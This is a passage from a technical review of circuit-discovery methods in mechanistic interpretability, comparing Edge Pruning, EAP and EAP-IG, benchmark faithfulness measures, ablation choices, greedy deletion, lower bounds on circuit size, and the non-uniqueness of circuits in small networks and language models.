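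Bhaskar and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B as it evaluated Boolean expressions, once with instructions in the prompt and once with worked examples. Each search removed more than 99.96% of the 3.9 million edges, leaving fewer than 1,600, and the circuits performed about as well as the full model. The two circuits overlapped substantially. Nobody knows the true circuit in a model of this size, so faithfulness was the only available check.

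Some networks fall between these extremes because they learn by gradient descent but have a circuit that someone chose in advance. Mueller and colleagues trained one to do indirect object identification and measured how well each method's edge scores separated the chosen circuit from the rest of the network. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random edge from the circuit scores higher than a random edge from outside it, so 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. EAP-IG with blended activations scored highest, at 0.81.

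Exact patching, one edge at a time, scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow, and that patching edges individually may miss interactions between them. Measuring individual edges more exactly did not produce a better circuit.

### Benchmark scores

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, covers four tasks: indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Faithfulness on this benchmark is

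f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the network has f = 1. The circuit–model distance (CMD) averages |1 − f| over circuit sizes, so 0 is perfect. The table gives some of Mueller and colleagues' distances, with the AUROC results in the last column.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | Harder science questions, Llama | Known circuit (AUROC) |
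|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients on whole components | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across all the models and tasks. The edge methods scored close to the maximum on indirect objects and arithmetic, but well below it on the science questions.

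However, a method can have a near-perfect distance even if its small circuits are unfaithful. The distance averages over circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits between 20% and 100% of the network account for 80% of the score, and circuits below 2% account for only 2%. If every circuit up to half the network recovered nothing, and faithfulness then rose steadily to 1, the distance would be 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is about what random scores get. By the same arithmetic, a method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the network and everything from 5% upwards would score about 0.03, the same as EAP on GPT-2 small. The benchmark therefore shows that the methods rank the important edges somewhere near the top, but not that a circuit with 1% of the edges is faithful.

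The best method depends on the measure. In the 2025 competition on the benchmark, one team filtered out edges whose estimated effect changed sign when it resampled the data, controlled the balance of helpful and harmful edges, and chose the final circuit with integer programming instead of a greedy search. It had the best distances on indirect objects, but on Llama's multiple-choice questions it scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP, where lower is better. Another team averaged the scores of four methods. Its paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), claims the best overall result on both of the benchmark's measures, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* concludes that there was no clear winner.

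The integer programming entry is also a small test of the hardness explanation, because it replaced a greedy choice with an exact one. Even with its two other changes, it lowered the distance on indirect objects by at most 0.01 relative to EAP-IG, so greedy selection evidently did little harm there. But the programme maximises a sum of edge scores rather than faithfulness itself, so this does not rule out a much better circuit that the scores fail to identify.

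More recent methods have not settled the matter. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that on Llama 3.1, RelP had the best distance on three tasks and the second best on the other two. MAttr, which leads the public leaderboard on the other measure, does badly on distance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with JuntaLearner on twelve combinations of model and task, and their totals give average distances of about 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. MAttr's distance is worse than that of the circuits chosen by random edge scores in the table, but the comparison is rough because those circuits consist of edges and MAttr's consist of whole components.

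*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes the distance measure too, arguing that a method that correctly identifies a strongly harmful component will include it in its small circuits, which lowers their faithfulness.

### Agreement at a fixed size

Comparing circuits of the same size avoids the averaging problem. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four methods 30 times per task, with a different sample of 100 prompts each time, and cut every circuit to the size of a published one. They measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts, replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts.

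On the indirect object task, the published circuit has 963 edges, about 3% of those in GPT-2 small, and it agreed with the model 99.0% of the time. EAP-IG's circuits averaged 98.1%, compared with 94.7% for ACDC, 90.5% for EAP, and 85.6% for Edge-SP, an older learned-mask method. On the greater-than task, scored by whether the predicted year came after the starting year, all four methods averaged above 95%.

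The published circuit and the four methods all did poorly on the docstring task, in which a small transformer with four attention layers has to name the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. The published circuit, which has 24 edges, agreed with the model only 34% of the time, and the four methods averaged between 28% and 37%.

Geng and colleagues also tested EAP-IG on ten networks whose circuits were known in advance. On each network, its circuits averaged at least 99.7% agreement with the network, equalling or beating the known circuit. This may be partly because the known circuits, as Geng and colleagues converted them, keep every outgoing edge of each component, including edges that may do nothing. But the result means that a circuit can agree with the network more often than the true mechanism does, so near-perfect agreement does not show that a search has found that mechanism.

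### Published circuits under statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* provides the strictest tests of faithfulness. One test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt and checks whether each scores higher about half the time. Another removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the rest of the model is statistically independent of the full model's. A third adds random edges to the circuit and checks whether the original edges matter more than the added ones.

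The two Tracr circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, passed the independence and minimality tests. The docstring circuit passed only the minimality test, and the indirect object and greater-than circuits failed all three. But none of the circuits was close to a random subnetwork.

A circuit can fail these tests without being badly wrong. One that scored very slightly below the full model on every prompt would fail the first test, because that test measures how consistently the two differ, not by how much.

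Adolfi and colleagues cite these results as evidence that heuristics perform poorly. But researchers built the indirect object, greater-than and docstring circuits by hand, so the circuits' failures are not direct evidence of what an algorithm such as ACDC can find. Hardness might still explain the failures, since people cannot search all subsets either. The strictness of the tests might also explain them, as might the researchers' decision to stop once they understood the main parts.

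The definitions behind such tests can also give misleading results. Wang and colleagues called a circuit complete if it still behaves like the full model after the same components are removed from both. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván constructed cases where removing components from an incomplete circuit makes it complete by this definition.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

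Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into an ablation test:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- what value to use as a replacement
- which word positions to ablate
- whether to corrupt a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

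The seven earlier studies reviewed each used a different combination of methods. Wang and colleagues, for example, specified the connections in their indirect object circuit but tested it by ablating whole heads.

The last choice alone can change whether a circuit appears faithful. In the network y = min(1, a + b), the circuit {a} looks completely faithful if one ablates b, and irrelevant if one ablates a. Both results are correct, because the first tests whether a is sufficient and the second tests whether it is necessary. Miller and colleagues find that seemingly minor changes in real experiments can also alter scores greatly, and conclude that these scores partly reflect the researchers' methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, offers six kinds of evaluation because a change of ablation can even reverse the ranking of search methods.

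Hardness cannot explain this problem, because scoring a fixed circuit twice involves no search. Geng and colleagues showed the same thing with pairs of equal-sized circuits, which they made by swapping random edges in and out of published circuits. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better KL score on one set of prompts was the one that agreed less often with the full model on another set. On the greater-than task, 4.4% of pairs were misranked when the replacement values came from other prompts, and 53.4% were misranked when the values were zeros.

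The KL score also misranked some pairs of circuits that search methods had produced. On the four language-model tasks, with replacement values from other prompts, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. In these pairs, the two circuits' agreement rates differed by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. Each rate came from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so a one-point gap is about three answers out of 300, and chance probably explains some of the misrankings.

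Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals, which put the remaining components in conditions that don't normally occur. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's signals on some connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and also worked on new prompts. However, they tried up to 50 random restorations per pair, and if each one just reshuffled the ranking, about ten would usually be enough to produce the correct order. It would be more informative to know how often the same procedure spoils a correct ranking.

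### Inputs that break a circuit

An average can hide prompts on which the circuit fails completely. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits for such prompts. For each task, they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's on all million pairings of 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones.

The indirect object circuit had an average divergence of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. If the model put all its probability on one word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.6%, and 14.64 would mean less than one in a million. The worst prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", which the model continued with "Tiffany" and the circuit with "them". Several of the other worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and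 uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

Much of the average divergence came from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's choice of corrupted prompts. The original tests used the same place and object in both prompts of a pair, whereas they allowed any combination. With matched pairs, the average fell from 5.15 to 0.59 for indirect objects, from 3.91 to 1.38 for docstrings and from 2.09 to 0.08 for greater-than. But the worst indirect object pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. The greater-than circuit did much better, giving the same most likely answer as the model even on its ten worst pairs.

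The original tests probably missed these failures because they looked at averages and used too narrow a set of prompts. The hardness of covering all possible inputs is a poor explanation, because the failures came from ordinary sentences built on the task's own template, with only eight possible objects, and random sampling was enough to find them.

### Different prompts, different circuits

Search methods also return different circuits when the prompts change. In Geng and colleagues' runs on an indirect-object task, each method produced 30 different circuits from 30 samples of prompts. EAP-IG's circuits still averaged 98% agreement with the model, so the variation had little effect on faithfulness.

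Researchers usually measure this variation with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges with 80 in common have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a finite sample and uses the index to measure how much the circuit changes with the sample. According to a summary in *Certified Circuits* (2026), the 2025 paper found that even paraphrasing the prompts markedly changes the circuits that EAP-IG finds.

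Some of the variation between discovered circuits is noise in the scores. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits on four models and three tasks. A modified method, CEAP, gave more stable circuits than EAP-IG at comparable faithfulness. Any variation that a better estimator removes was not due to the difficulty of the underlying search.

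Other variation comes from the model itself. The same work found that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand and ranked the edges of Gemma-2-2B by importance for each type. The rankings fell into about five groups. The model's accuracy also depends on operand order, sometimes differing by more than 20 percentage points when the longer number moves from first to second place. A single circuit for "addition" would then be an average over several computations, and even a perfect search could return a circuit that fits none of them well.

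The faithfulness scores are also noisy. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated how far apart two measurements of the same circuit can be when only the test prompts change. With 200 prompts per test, the median gap was 5.6 percentage points. For one task variant, the gap was about 122 points, because the fully ablated model scored almost as well as the intact one. The denominator m(N) − m(∅) was then close to zero, so small changes in the numerator caused very large changes in f.

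### Telling the explanations apart

Computational hardness explains a heuristic's failure only if some circuit of the same size scores better on the same measure, the heuristic misses it, and finding it takes far more computation. Only the first two conditions held for one of Geng and colleagues' networks with a known circuit. EAP's circuits agreed with the full network 26% of the time, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size agreed 100% of the time. EAP-IG typically takes only about five times as much computation as EAP, so EAP's failure here came from the method's weakness rather than computational hardness.

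Other explanations make different predictions. If the metric is the problem, changing the ablation will change whether the same circuits are judged faithful, as it did on the greater-than task. If there are too few prompts, circuits found from separate samples should become more alike as the samples grow. If the circuits still differ with very large samples from one template, the network probably has several circuits that can perform the task, or the search depends on arbitrary choices such as the order of deletion.

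If researchers divide the network into the wrong components, every method should fail until they divide it differently. The benchmark gives some evidence of this, since integrated gradients scored 0.27 on GPT-2 small with whole components and 0.03 with edges. But the benchmark counts a component as all its outgoing edges, which makes circuits of whole components look large, so part of the gap comes from how it measures size.

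The docstring task is a better candidate for real hardness, because neither the researchers nor any of the four methods found 24 edges that agreed with the model much more than a third of the time. If a solver or a far longer search found a 24-edge circuit with 90% agreement, the earlier failures would probably be due to too little computation. If a solver proved that no such circuit exists, the cause would be the size limit or the choice of edges as components. The ablation may also be responsible, since matching the corrupted prompts more closely cut the published docstring circuit's average divergence by almost two thirds.

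## Do the heuristics find minimal circuits?

A circuit may be called minimal because it has no superfluous parts, because no smaller faithful circuit exists in the network, or because it is the only faithful circuit without superfluous parts. In the six-node XOR network from the first section, the circuit {v2, v4} is minimal only in the first sense. The circuit {v1} is half its size, and three other pairs of nodes also give the right output with no superfluous nodes.

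### Where greedy deletion stops

ACDC and many other heuristics go through the components and delete each one that the circuit does not need. The XOR network should output x2, and the table shows what it outputs when one node is removed.

| Node removed | Output of the remaining five |
|---|---|
| v1 | 0 |
| v2 or v3 | x1 XOR x2 |
| v4 or v5 | x1 |
| v6 | x2 |

Only v6 can be removed. It always contributes 0, so removing it leaves the other rows unchanged. The order of testing therefore makes no difference, and repeated passes don't help. Greedy deletion always ends with {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, which is five times the size of the smallest circuit. Every node in this set is a breaking point, so testing the nodes one at a time would suggest that all five are necessary.

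Deleting a set of nodes leaves the network's output unchanged exactly when those nodes XOR to 0 on every input. No single node except v6 meets this condition, but the pairs {v2, v3} and {v4, v5} do. An algorithm that also tested pairs would delete both and reach {v1}. But testing larger sets does not always help. The set {v1, v3, v5} also XORs to 0, and deleting it leaves {v2, v4}, from which nothing more can be deleted. Larger sets also require far more tests, since the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs.

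Hadad and colleagues prove that the gap between greedy deletion and the smallest circuit can be as large as one likes. Their network takes an input x between 0 and 1 and computes

x + (p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + … + (pₘ − qₘ),

where every p and q also equals x. Each bracket is 0, so the output is x. Deleting any single term changes the output to 0 or 2x, so greedy deletion keeps everything. With 100 pairs it keeps 201 terms, although the first term alone gives the right output. So does any one of the p terms, which means that this network has 101 different smallest circuits.

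Training is unlikely to produce cancellation this exact. In GPT-2 small, the heads that lower the score of the correct name only partly offset the name movers, and practical faithfulness tests allow a circuit to fall somewhat short of the full model. Measuring how much larger than necessary greedy deletion's circuit is on a trained network requires some information about the size of the network's smallest circuit.

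### Bounding the size from below

Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to prove a lower bound on circuit size without finding the smallest circuit. If the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that adding components never breaks faithfulness, a blocking set is any set of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness.

Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. If a faithful circuit contained none, it would lie entirely within what remains after removing the set. Because the test is monotone, the remainder would also be faithful, which contradicts the definition of a blocking set. A faithful circuit therefore can't be smaller than the smallest set that includes a component from every blocking set. This lower bound holds even if only some blocking sets are known, and finding more can raise it but never lower it.

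The clique network with the triangle ABC and the extra line CD has ten neurons, and its output stays on only if at least three of its four line neurons are on. Removing the input neuron or the output neuron turns the output off. Removing A, B or C does too, because each of these points belongs to at least two lines, so at most two line neurons stay on. Each of these five neurons is a blocking set by itself, so a faithful circuit has at least five neurons.

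Blocking sets of two neurons raise the bound to eight. Removing any two of the four lines leaves at most two, so a faithful circuit must keep at least three. Removing D together with AB, BC or CA also breaks the network, so a circuit without D must keep all three of those lines. The smallest set that hits all these blocking sets consists of the triangle's points and lines plus the input and output neurons. This set is faithful, so it is the smallest circuit. Greedy deletion that starts with AB ends with nine neurons, and the bound shows that this may be one too many.

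Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-complete. Hadad and colleagues use a solver for MaxSAT, the optimisation version of SAT, because such solvers often do well on this problem in practice.

### How close greedy circuits came

Hadad and colleagues compared greedy circuits with the bound on their MNIST network, which has 34 neurons. They used 50 images, one per run, and considered a circuit faithful if its score for the correct digit stayed within 2 of the full network's throughout a small region around the image. They took the values for ablated neurons from a slightly larger region. They looked for blocking sets of at most three neurons. The network has 6,579 sets of that size, and each may need its own verifier query, limited to 30 seconds.

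No greedy circuit was smaller than the bound, and some matched it exactly. In some runs the verifier also certified the hitting set as faithful, which would prove that it is a smallest circuit if the test is monotone. Hadad and colleagues show the comparison in a scatter plot but do not state how many circuits met the bound or the average gap. They left out one run, which returned an empty circuit because its replacement values came from images so similar to the original that the test passed even with every neuron ablated.

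The experiment shows that greedy deletion can reach the bound in a small trained network, but not how often it does. Where the circuit is larger than the bound, the circuit may not be minimal or the bound may be too low. For example, suppose a network computes y = min(1, a + b + c + d) and all four components are 1. The smallest blocking set contains all four, so a search limited to sets of three finds none and gives a bound of zero, although a faithful circuit needs one component.

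When the greedy circuit is the same size as the lower bound, it is guaranteed to be minimal only if the faithfulness test is monotone. In the XOR network, removing any one of v1 to v5 breaks the output, so each would count as a blocking set and the method would give a lower bound of five. The greedy circuit also has five nodes and passes the faithfulness test, but the smallest circuit has one. The theorem excludes this case because the XOR test is not monotone, but the MNIST test may not be monotone either. Agreement between the two sizes is weaker evidence of minimality than it appears, because greedy deletion and the bound both start from the full network and remove a few components, so both can miss a circuit that works only once most of the network is removed.

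The method is also hard to scale. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 498,000 sets of up to three, and its edges form nearly 6 trillion such sets.

### Superfluous parts in language models

Nobody has established the size of the smallest circuit for the standard language-model tasks, so researchers rely on weaker evidence. They often start by checking whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts, but some checks are stricter than others.

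Wang and colleagues used a permissive rule for their 26 heads in GPT-2 small. A head v passes if, for some set K of other heads in the circuit, removing v after K changes the score substantially. In y = min(1, a + b), both components pass, because when b is gone, removing a takes the output from 1 to 0. This rule suits their aim of including everything the model uses for the task, even backups. But a circuit that passes can still be twice as large as the smallest faithful one.

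*Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies transformers that fit formulas to data, uses a stricter rule. Ablating any one component of the circuit must lower performance by at least a set amount when everything outside the circuit is already ablated. This rule tests for local minimality with a threshold, and the five-node XOR circuit would pass it.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* compares each edge's effect with the effects of randomly chosen edges. Its appendix reports that every edge in the induction circuit and the Tracr circuits had an effect that stood out from those of the random edges. The indirect object circuit had a few edges that could be removed with little effect, as Wang and colleagues had already noticed. In the docstring circuit, fewer than half of the edges stood out.

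The spare edges in these hand-built circuits reveal little about search algorithms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides evidence about one such algorithm, ACDC, which it ran on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, continuing "A B C D … A B C" with D. The prompts used tokens from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a mixed control group. Three runs for each combination of model and token group gave 75 circuits.

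Circuits from different bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger. But in every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges that appeared in most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Many of the edges that differed between circuits therefore added little to performance.

The same experiments show that a circuit's reported size can be misleading, because its accuracy may depend on edges that the size doesn't count. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each component in it, including edges that the search did not select. This raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

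### Smaller circuits from better searches

If one method finds a smaller circuit than another at the same faithfulness, the other method's circuit was not the smallest. Bhaskar and colleagues compared methods this way on GPT-2 small, using standard tasks. Edge Pruning, which learns a mask for each edge, found circuits with less than half as many edges as those from earlier methods, and they matched the full model's predictions equally well. On a version of indirect object identification with several sentence templates, the next-best method's circuit had 2.65 times as many edges as Edge Pruning's.

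The earlier heuristics' circuits were therefore well over twice the necessary size on that task. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute such failures to ACDC and EAP judging edges one at a time, which misses interactions between them. The same weakness makes greedy deletion fail on the XOR network, although the comparison does not show that cancellation was the cause here. The excess may be even larger, because a still smaller circuit may exist.

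Comparisons between methods mean little unless the methods use the same faithfulness test. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a three-edge circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, whereas the published circuit has 963 edges. But they set all other edges to zero and require only that the circuit give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so it does not have to reproduce how strongly the model favors the right name or what it predicts about other words.

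Edge Pruning exactly recovered the planted circuits in two Tracr networks, so it added no edges beyond them. The planted circuits may not be the smallest, though, because a compiler can implement a program with more edges than it needs. A larger problem is that researchers design these benchmarks around one right answer, and a trained network may have many.

### Counting every circuit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether circuits are unique in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. Its 18 connections have about 262,000 subsets. They ran each possible circuit with everything else deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

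They then interpreted each circuit by assigning logic gates, such as AND and OR, to its neurons in ways consistent with their activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total. So even if a researcher knew which circuit to study, its activations would not determine which algorithm it runs.

The 85 circuits are faithful, but they are not all minimal. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit with perfect accuracy, including the full network and any circuit with idle parts, so the count does not show how many are minimal. In the six-node XOR network, only five of the 16 faithful circuits are subset-minimal. However, Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

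When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are underestimates because the search considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network that computes more functions has less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, so they might have fewer alternative circuits per task than these small networks.

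Méloux and colleagues still found many alternative circuits in a larger network, which they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They examined only its last few layers, which have ten neurons including their three inputs, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output of those layers. Combining any of these with all of the earlier layers gives a faithful circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 faithful circuits.

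### Different circuits in one language model

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 by learning a set of edge masks for indirect object identification, then repeating the search with a penalty on each edge that the first circuit had used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Over 20 such searches, the number of edges common to all the circuits fell steadily. Each edge in the three-edge circuit was also dispensable, because the search still found good circuits with that edge removed.

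Chen and colleagues argue that this differs from the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, which are largely inactive until the main heads fail. They think a model normally uses many overlapping mechanisms, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that many circuits exist. The search silences about 96% of the edges and adjusts tens of thousands of masks until a small part of the model passes a test with two possible answers. The model never normally runs this way, so some of the circuits may be able to do the task without contributing to it in the full model.

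Removing the first circuit and keeping every other edge reduced accuracy to 46.2%, about what guessing between two names would give. This does not establish that the model needs the first circuit, because the remaining edges included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, and the second circuit has perfect accuracy on its own. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are vital to both, or the other remaining edges disrupt the second circuit. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal damages the model, so it favoured circuits that would pass this test.

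*All Circuits Lead to Rome* and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* give different impressions of how much alternative circuits have in common. Repeated runs of ACDC produced circuits with a shared core that accounted for nearly all of their performance, whereas Chen and colleagues found that the intersection shrank steadily as they compared more circuits. The papers used different tasks and different searches. Ordinary runs show which circuits a method tends to return, while a penalty on overlap shows how different a circuit can be and still work, so both results could hold for the same model.

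*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats its 75 circuits as samples from a class of interchangeable ones. To check that its tests could detect different mechanisms, the paper also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised answer after another. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six models, and the tests detected the difference. The paper recommends repeating a search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This works if the circuits share a core, but the five subset-minimal circuits of the six-node XOR network do not. No node appears in more than two of them, so a majority vote would return an empty circuit.

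A model can also use several mechanisms for one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used EAP-IG to find circuits for variants of the same task, and a circuit for one variant often failed on another. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the variants differed in the position of the relevant item in a task about linking entities. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their combined edges, but those for the first and eighth positions shared only 41%. A single circuit for all the variants would have to include parts that some prompts do not need, so its size would depend on how broadly the researcher defined the task.

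*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits for different tasks overlap substantially when the components are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, because the circuits contain mostly the same MLP blocks. Such a circuit can be faithful and still reveal little about how the model does a particular task.

### If good circuits are plentiful

Having many faithful circuits might help explain why fast searches succeed, but the number alone is not enough. In Méloux and colleagues' small XOR network, 85 of about 262,000 subsets of connections are perfect circuits, or roughly one in 3,000, so random guessing would find one fairly quickly. A language model could have a huge number of good circuits that still make up a negligible share of its subsets. But searches that follow gradients or delete components do not guess at random, and they need only some route to a good circuit. With a monotone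 test, greedy deletion always reaches a subset-minimal circuit, however rare those are.

Finding one of many good circuits is much easier than finding the smallest. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with Adolfi and colleagues' hardness theorems, because a model can have thousands of acceptable circuits and one smallest circuit that nobody can find. Even if several circuits tied for smallest, finding one of them could still be hard.

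If a search returns one of many possible circuits, the researcher can claim that this part of the network is enough for the behaviour under the stated ablation, but not that the network produces the behaviour this way. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a non-unique explanation may be acceptable if it is useful for prediction or control. They compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If a unique explanation matters, they suggest adding requirements, such as a causal justification for every component left out.

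Finding one circuit may not be enough to control a behaviour. In a network that computes y = min(1, a + b), a search may return the faithful circuit {a}, but removing a doesn't switch off the behaviour because b can still produce it. Hadad and colleagues prove that, for a monotone test, the smallest set of components that blocks a behaviour when removed is the smallest set that includes at least one component from every faithful circuit. The faithful circuits here are {a}, {b} and {a, b}, so both components must be removed, even though each is a smallest circuit by itself.

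## Do trained networks have structure that a search can exploit?

A fast search can succeed on a problem that is hard in the worst case if the instances it is run on share some regularity that makes its shortcuts reliable. For circuit discovery, five properties would help.

| Property | What a search could do with it |
|---|---|
| Sparsity: few components matter for a given task | Discard most of the network early |
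| Additivity: ablating several components together has about the same effect as the sum of their separate ablations | Rank components by their separate effects and keep the top ones |
| Smoothness: gradients predict the effects of patching | Replace thousands of patching runs with one backward pass |
| Modularity: components that work together have few connections to the rest | Search one group at a time |
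| Single roles: each component has one main job | Pick out likely components by reading their descriptions |

### Few neurons, many connections

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* measured sparsity in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model should follow "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". The paper scored each neuron in the MLP blocks with relevance patching (RelP) on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set the others to their average activation. On 40 new pairs, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons recovered almost all of its preference for the right verb. Ablating only those 200 removed almost all of that preference.

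The result depends on what counts as a component. An MLP block computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce its output. The circuits were about 100 times larger when the paper used the mixed outputs as components instead of the activations. The test was also lenient, because the attention heads kept running and the ablated neurons were set to their average values. The circuit therefore didn't need neurons to supply whatever stays the same from sentence to sentence.

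The connections were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the paper needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness.

A long tail of small contributions would make circuits much larger. Suppose the neurons' effects add up and the neuron ranked r has 1/r of the top neuron's effect. With 459,000 neurons, the top 200 would account for only 43% of the total effect, and reaching 90% would take about 117,000. Verb agreement is evidently not like this. Even if it were, sorting the neurons by effect would still find the smallest circuit, so a long tail alone doesn't make circuits hard to find.

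Other tasks involve more neurons with small scores. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same paper's search kept 257 neurons, each with a score of at least 0.5% of the total for the five most likely next words. The researchers read automatic descriptions of the neurons and picked out 23 that fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. This suggests that the circuit has an interpretable core, but the researchers did not show that the other 234 neurons are unnecessary.

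### How much additivity a search needs

Finding a smallest circuit is easy when ablation losses are exactly additive and the circuit only has to avoid losing too much of the score. Approximate additivity also helps. Suppose that, for every set of components, the loss from ablating them together differs from the sum of their separate losses by at most η, and the largest acceptable loss is T. A search can then remove components in order of their separate losses, smallest first, as long as the sum stays within T − η. The true loss will be at most T.

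The circuit that remains is no larger than the smallest circuit whose loss is at most T − 2η. Suppose a circuit meets that stricter limit and leaves out r components. The separate losses of those components add up to at most T − η. The r components with the smallest losses add up to no more than that, so the sort removes at least r components. With T = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the sorted circuit is at least as small as the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.3. Once η exceeds half of T, the stricter limit is negative and the guarantee is of little use.

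In GPT-2 small, η is large for some of the most important components. For the main name movers in the indirect object circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures imply that the effect hidden by later heads' compensation was about seven times the effect measured by ordinary patching.

There is less evidence for neurons. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, reports that small sets of neurons act as causal choke points in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The post expresses less confidence that this holds across tasks and models. Choke points are also evidence of sparsity, not of additivity. Measuring η over many random sets of components in several models would show whether the name movers are typical.

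### How well gradients predict patches

Attribution patching sometimes agrees with real patching well enough to be useful, and sometimes hardly at all. The correlation between them was about 0.52 (an R² of 0.27) in Syed and colleagues' small model, but close to zero for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large.

RelP's estimates for the same MLP outputs closely matched the effects of actually patching them. RelP treats quantities such as the attention weights as constants, so this match means a single patch probably doesn't change them enough to matter. On the one task tested, the effects of patching were therefore predictable with a better formula than the plain gradient.

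The subject-verb experiment supports the same conclusion. RelP needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients to reach the same faithfulness, even though it used one backward pass instead of ten.

Accurately predicting the effects of single patches does not guarantee a small circuit, because each component is scored without accounting for the others. The clearest evidence of this comes from networks trained to have small circuits.

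### Networks trained to have small circuits

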